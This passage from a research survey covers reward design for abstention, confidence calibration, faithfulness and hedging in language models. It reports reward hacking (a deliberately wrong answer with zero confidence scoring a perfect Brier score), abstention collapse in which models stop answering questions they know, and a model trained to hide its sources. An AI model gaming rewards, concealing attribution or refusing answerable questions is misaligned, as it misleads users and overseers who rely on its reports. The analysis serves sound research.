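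The researchers fine-tuned small open models on all 260 tasks at once and tested them on cases outside the training data. The largest, Lawma 8B, got 87% right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the commercial models they prompted, got 78%, and always choosing the most common label would have scored 40%. A version of Lawma with only 135 million parameters scored 77%. The commercial models date from early 2025 or before, so the gap may be smaller now.

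Lawma's largest reported gain over Claude, 30 percentage points, was in identifying the ideological direction of the lower court's decision. To answer this from the opinion, a model has to separate the lower court's ruling from the Supreme Court's. But a model could also learn a shortcut, such as relying on how often the Supreme Court reverses, so the gain doesn't prove that Lawma distinguishes the two courts' views.

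In a separate experiment on ten of the tasks, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model matched Claude on seven, typically with only a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning helped much less on courts the model had not trained on. A model fine-tuned only on appeals court tasks improved by up to 18.8 points on Supreme Court tasks, but the gain shrank to 11.3 points as training went on. It ended at about 52%, compared with 82% for the model trained on both.

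Older work shows much the same pattern. *LegalBench* and similar collections test models without further training, but *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) compared models before and after fine-tuning on paragraphs of Supreme Court opinions that law students had sorted by mode of reasoning. Even the largest models did poorly when given only the annotators' instructions, and many models did well after fine-tuning.

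None of the ten tasks that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues highlight separates holdings from dicta. They also gave the models only majority opinions, so the models never had to distinguish a dissent from the decision. Still, judging by the accuracy scores, a holding-and-dictum classifier seems affordable. Labelling a few hundred statements would be a modest project for a law school, if the lawyers could agree on the labels. Reserved questions would be an easier place to start, since judges usually announce them explicitly. The accuracy scores don't show what a fine-tuned model does when no label fits, and training that forces it to choose a label could teach it to label everything.

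### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The simplest version for abstention, used in TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, the formula above gives a threshold of 50%. *TIAR* (2026) criticises this reward for applying the same threshold to every question, however hard.

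*TIAR* proposes a reward for abstaining that rises with the question's difficulty. It is +1 if all the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. The search-agent study *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) starts from a similar idea. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time, abstaining earns about 0.7 points, while answering earns 0.3 on average. The method then lowers the reward for abstaining if the model abstains too often and raises it if the model abstains too seldom.

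Both designs push the model harder on very easy and very hard questions. But before any adjustment for the refusal rate, both make answering worthwhile at a 50% chance of being right. Most lawyers would want a much higher threshold for a legal citation.

The effect of rewarding abstention varies a lot between models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions with different rewards for "I don't know". At a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and it said "I don't know" to 41% of the questions. Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question at the same reward, but at a reward of −0.5 it abstained on almost none and got half the questions wrong. On open-ended questions, the method failed because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for the training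 to reinforce it.

Users can't adjust any of these thresholds after training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training a single model to follow whatever target the prompt states, using the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. In an earlier attempt, the model had behaved the same at every target. The paper attributes this failure largely to a step in GRPO, a common training method. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

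Suppose the model answers wrongly in half of a group and abstains in the other half. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the rewards are −1 and 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives adjusted rewards of −1 and +1. With a penalty of 4, the average is −2 and the standard deviation is 2, so the adjusted rewards are again −1 and +1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore removes the difference between the small penalty and the large one.

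He and colleagues dropped the division. Without it, penalties become enormous as the target approaches 100% and can dominate the training, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training. The scaling multiplies all the rewards for a given target by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect whether answering is worthwhile.

Qwen3-4B was trained on 30,000 maths problems and general-knowledge questions and tested on eight benchmarks. When the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Together, these figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 26% of all questions to 10%, and right answers from about 55% to 41%. For every 100 questions, the model gave roughly 16 fewer wrong answers but also 14 fewer right ones, which is an improvement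 only for someone who minds errors much more than unanswered questions.

At the 90% target, the model's accuracy was still well below 90%. Most of the shortfall probably comes from questions about obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, which tests such facts, the model's accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the target. This training works worst on questions of this kind, such as when a lawyer asks for 95% certainty about an obscure precedent.

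### When a model stops answering

Abstention training can also fail completely. *KARL* (2026) finds that the fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 can make a model abstain too much early in training, and that the model may never recover. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, they all get the same reward, so training no longer reinforces any answer over another.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains the collapse mathematically and reproduces it. The collapse can occur when answering every question would lose points on average. The model then scores better by answering less, and because its decisions about different questions share parameters, it answers less even where it knows the answer. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour. But the effects of the reward and this term are both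 proportional to how readily the model's chance of answering can still change, which approaches zero as the model stops answering.

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions and tested it on 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. Within ten training steps, the model's median chance of answering one of these questions fell from 100% to less than 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering questions it knew. When the researchers removed only that signal in a control run, the model went on answering the easy questions.

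The average reward rises during such a collapse, because not answering scores zero and the model had been losing points, so someone watching only the reward curve would think the training was working. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. Che and colleagues chose the mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points, so their result shows that a collapse can happen but not how often it does. He and colleagues trained with a range of targets, including many low ones at which answering usually gains points, and this may be why their model avoided the problem.

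The alternative that Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every question in training and also report its confidence *c*, a number from 0 to 1. The user applies a threshold later. The confidence part of the reward is a Brier score,

1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average, a model maximises this by reporting its true chance of being right.

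A model rewarded only on its Brier score can score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. If it is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence, it scores 0.76 on average. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports zero confidence, it scores a perfect 1. Che and colleagues fix this by adding two points for a right answer, which raises the average for the honest attempt to 0.8 + 0.76 = 1.56 and leaves the deliberate error at 1.

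With this reward and a similar mixture of questions, the small model's coverage (the share of questions for which its confidence cleared the threshold) rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy, but it was trained only once. The researchers used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they didn't test whether a model can state an accurate confidence figure in words.

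He and colleagues compared their own method with RLCR, an earlier method that trains a model to state its confidence alongside its answer. The 30-billion-parameter model met its accuracy targets slightly better with their method and also scored higher overall. With the 4-billion-parameter model, RLCR missed the targets by more but had the better overall score. Neither method is clearly superior on this evidence. A stated confidence lets a firm change its threshold without changing the prompt, but RLCR's model reported only round values such as 0.7 and 0.8, which makes fine adjustments impossible.

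All these methods train a model's answers to reflect its own limits. That would help with the missing holdings in Demir's test, where the distilled copy of a decision model was well calibrated but too cautious. It could also offset reasoning training's tendency to reduce abstention, which AbstentionBench found. But none of the rewards distinguishes "I don't know what the court decided" from "the court did not decide". A model could learn to give the first reply to every question about unopened emails and lose no points. To teach the second reply, a developer would have to include reserved questions in the training data and, on those questions, score "the court left this open" as 1 and "I don't know" as 0.

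### Rewards for staying with the text

A different kind of reward depends on whether the answer follows from the document. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) scores a model's answers by asking a language model questions about them, such as "Is the answer supported by the context, regardless of whether it seems ..." The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with this reward on data with no special connection to faithfulness. They then tested the model on FaithEval, a benchmark in which the supplied text contradicts what the model has learned about the world.

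Rewarding faithfulness improved performance on FaithEval, so the training to follow the text carried over to new material. Ordinary training on questions with checkable answers also raised performance above the untrained model's, so the faithfulness reward does not account for all of the gain.

This training is closer to what a summariser needs, since it rewards the model for reporting what a document says even if it seems wrong. It should also discourage a model from inventing a ruling on unopened emails, because sentence (6) supports neither a yes nor a no. But a judge that accepts any answer on the right topic, as some citation checkers do, would reward the invention.

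Attribution is a harder problem for this reward. Suppose the prompt contains only the landlord's account of the dispute and the model answers, "Tenants in the building have always given notice by letter." A judge that checks only whether the context supports the answer may well accept it, though an accurate answer would attribute the claim to the landlord. The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to hide its sources might therefore do well under this reward, because it follows the supplied text closely and drops only the attribution. It would be a small change to have the judge also check whether the answer names the person who made each claim. The reward also risks encouraging needless abstention, since a model can avoid unsupported statements by saying very little.

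### Tuning hedge words

Developers could also train models to express doubt in words, so that "probably" means the same thing each time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, trained no models but measured what such training would have to fix. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, they had it answer the question again several times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence.

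For each hedge, Liu and Cohan averaged a model's confidence on one set of questions and checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence on other questions. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and by 26 on other sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 8 and 12 points. Much of the apparent consistency in how models ranked hedges came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

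A developer could reward a model for choosing hedges that match its confidence, which would help users who ask it factual questions. The same habit could make its summaries misleading. If a radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia", the model's confidence that it read the note correctly doesn't justify using a stronger word than "possible". If the radiologist wrote "pneumonia" and the model had trouble interpreting the report, adding "possible" to the summary would attribute the model's doubt to the radiologist.

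Training a model to preserve hedges in summaries would require a reward that compares each summary's wording with its source's. The source texts could include the clinical notes that Du and colleagues searched, which contain thousands of hedged diagnoses, and IPCC reports, which attach standard confidence terms to their findings. The reward would have to penalise added doubt as well as lost doubt, or the model could score well by hedging everything. Models already preserve some hedges when a prompt names dropping them as an error, so training would probably have to strengthen a habit more than teach a new skill.
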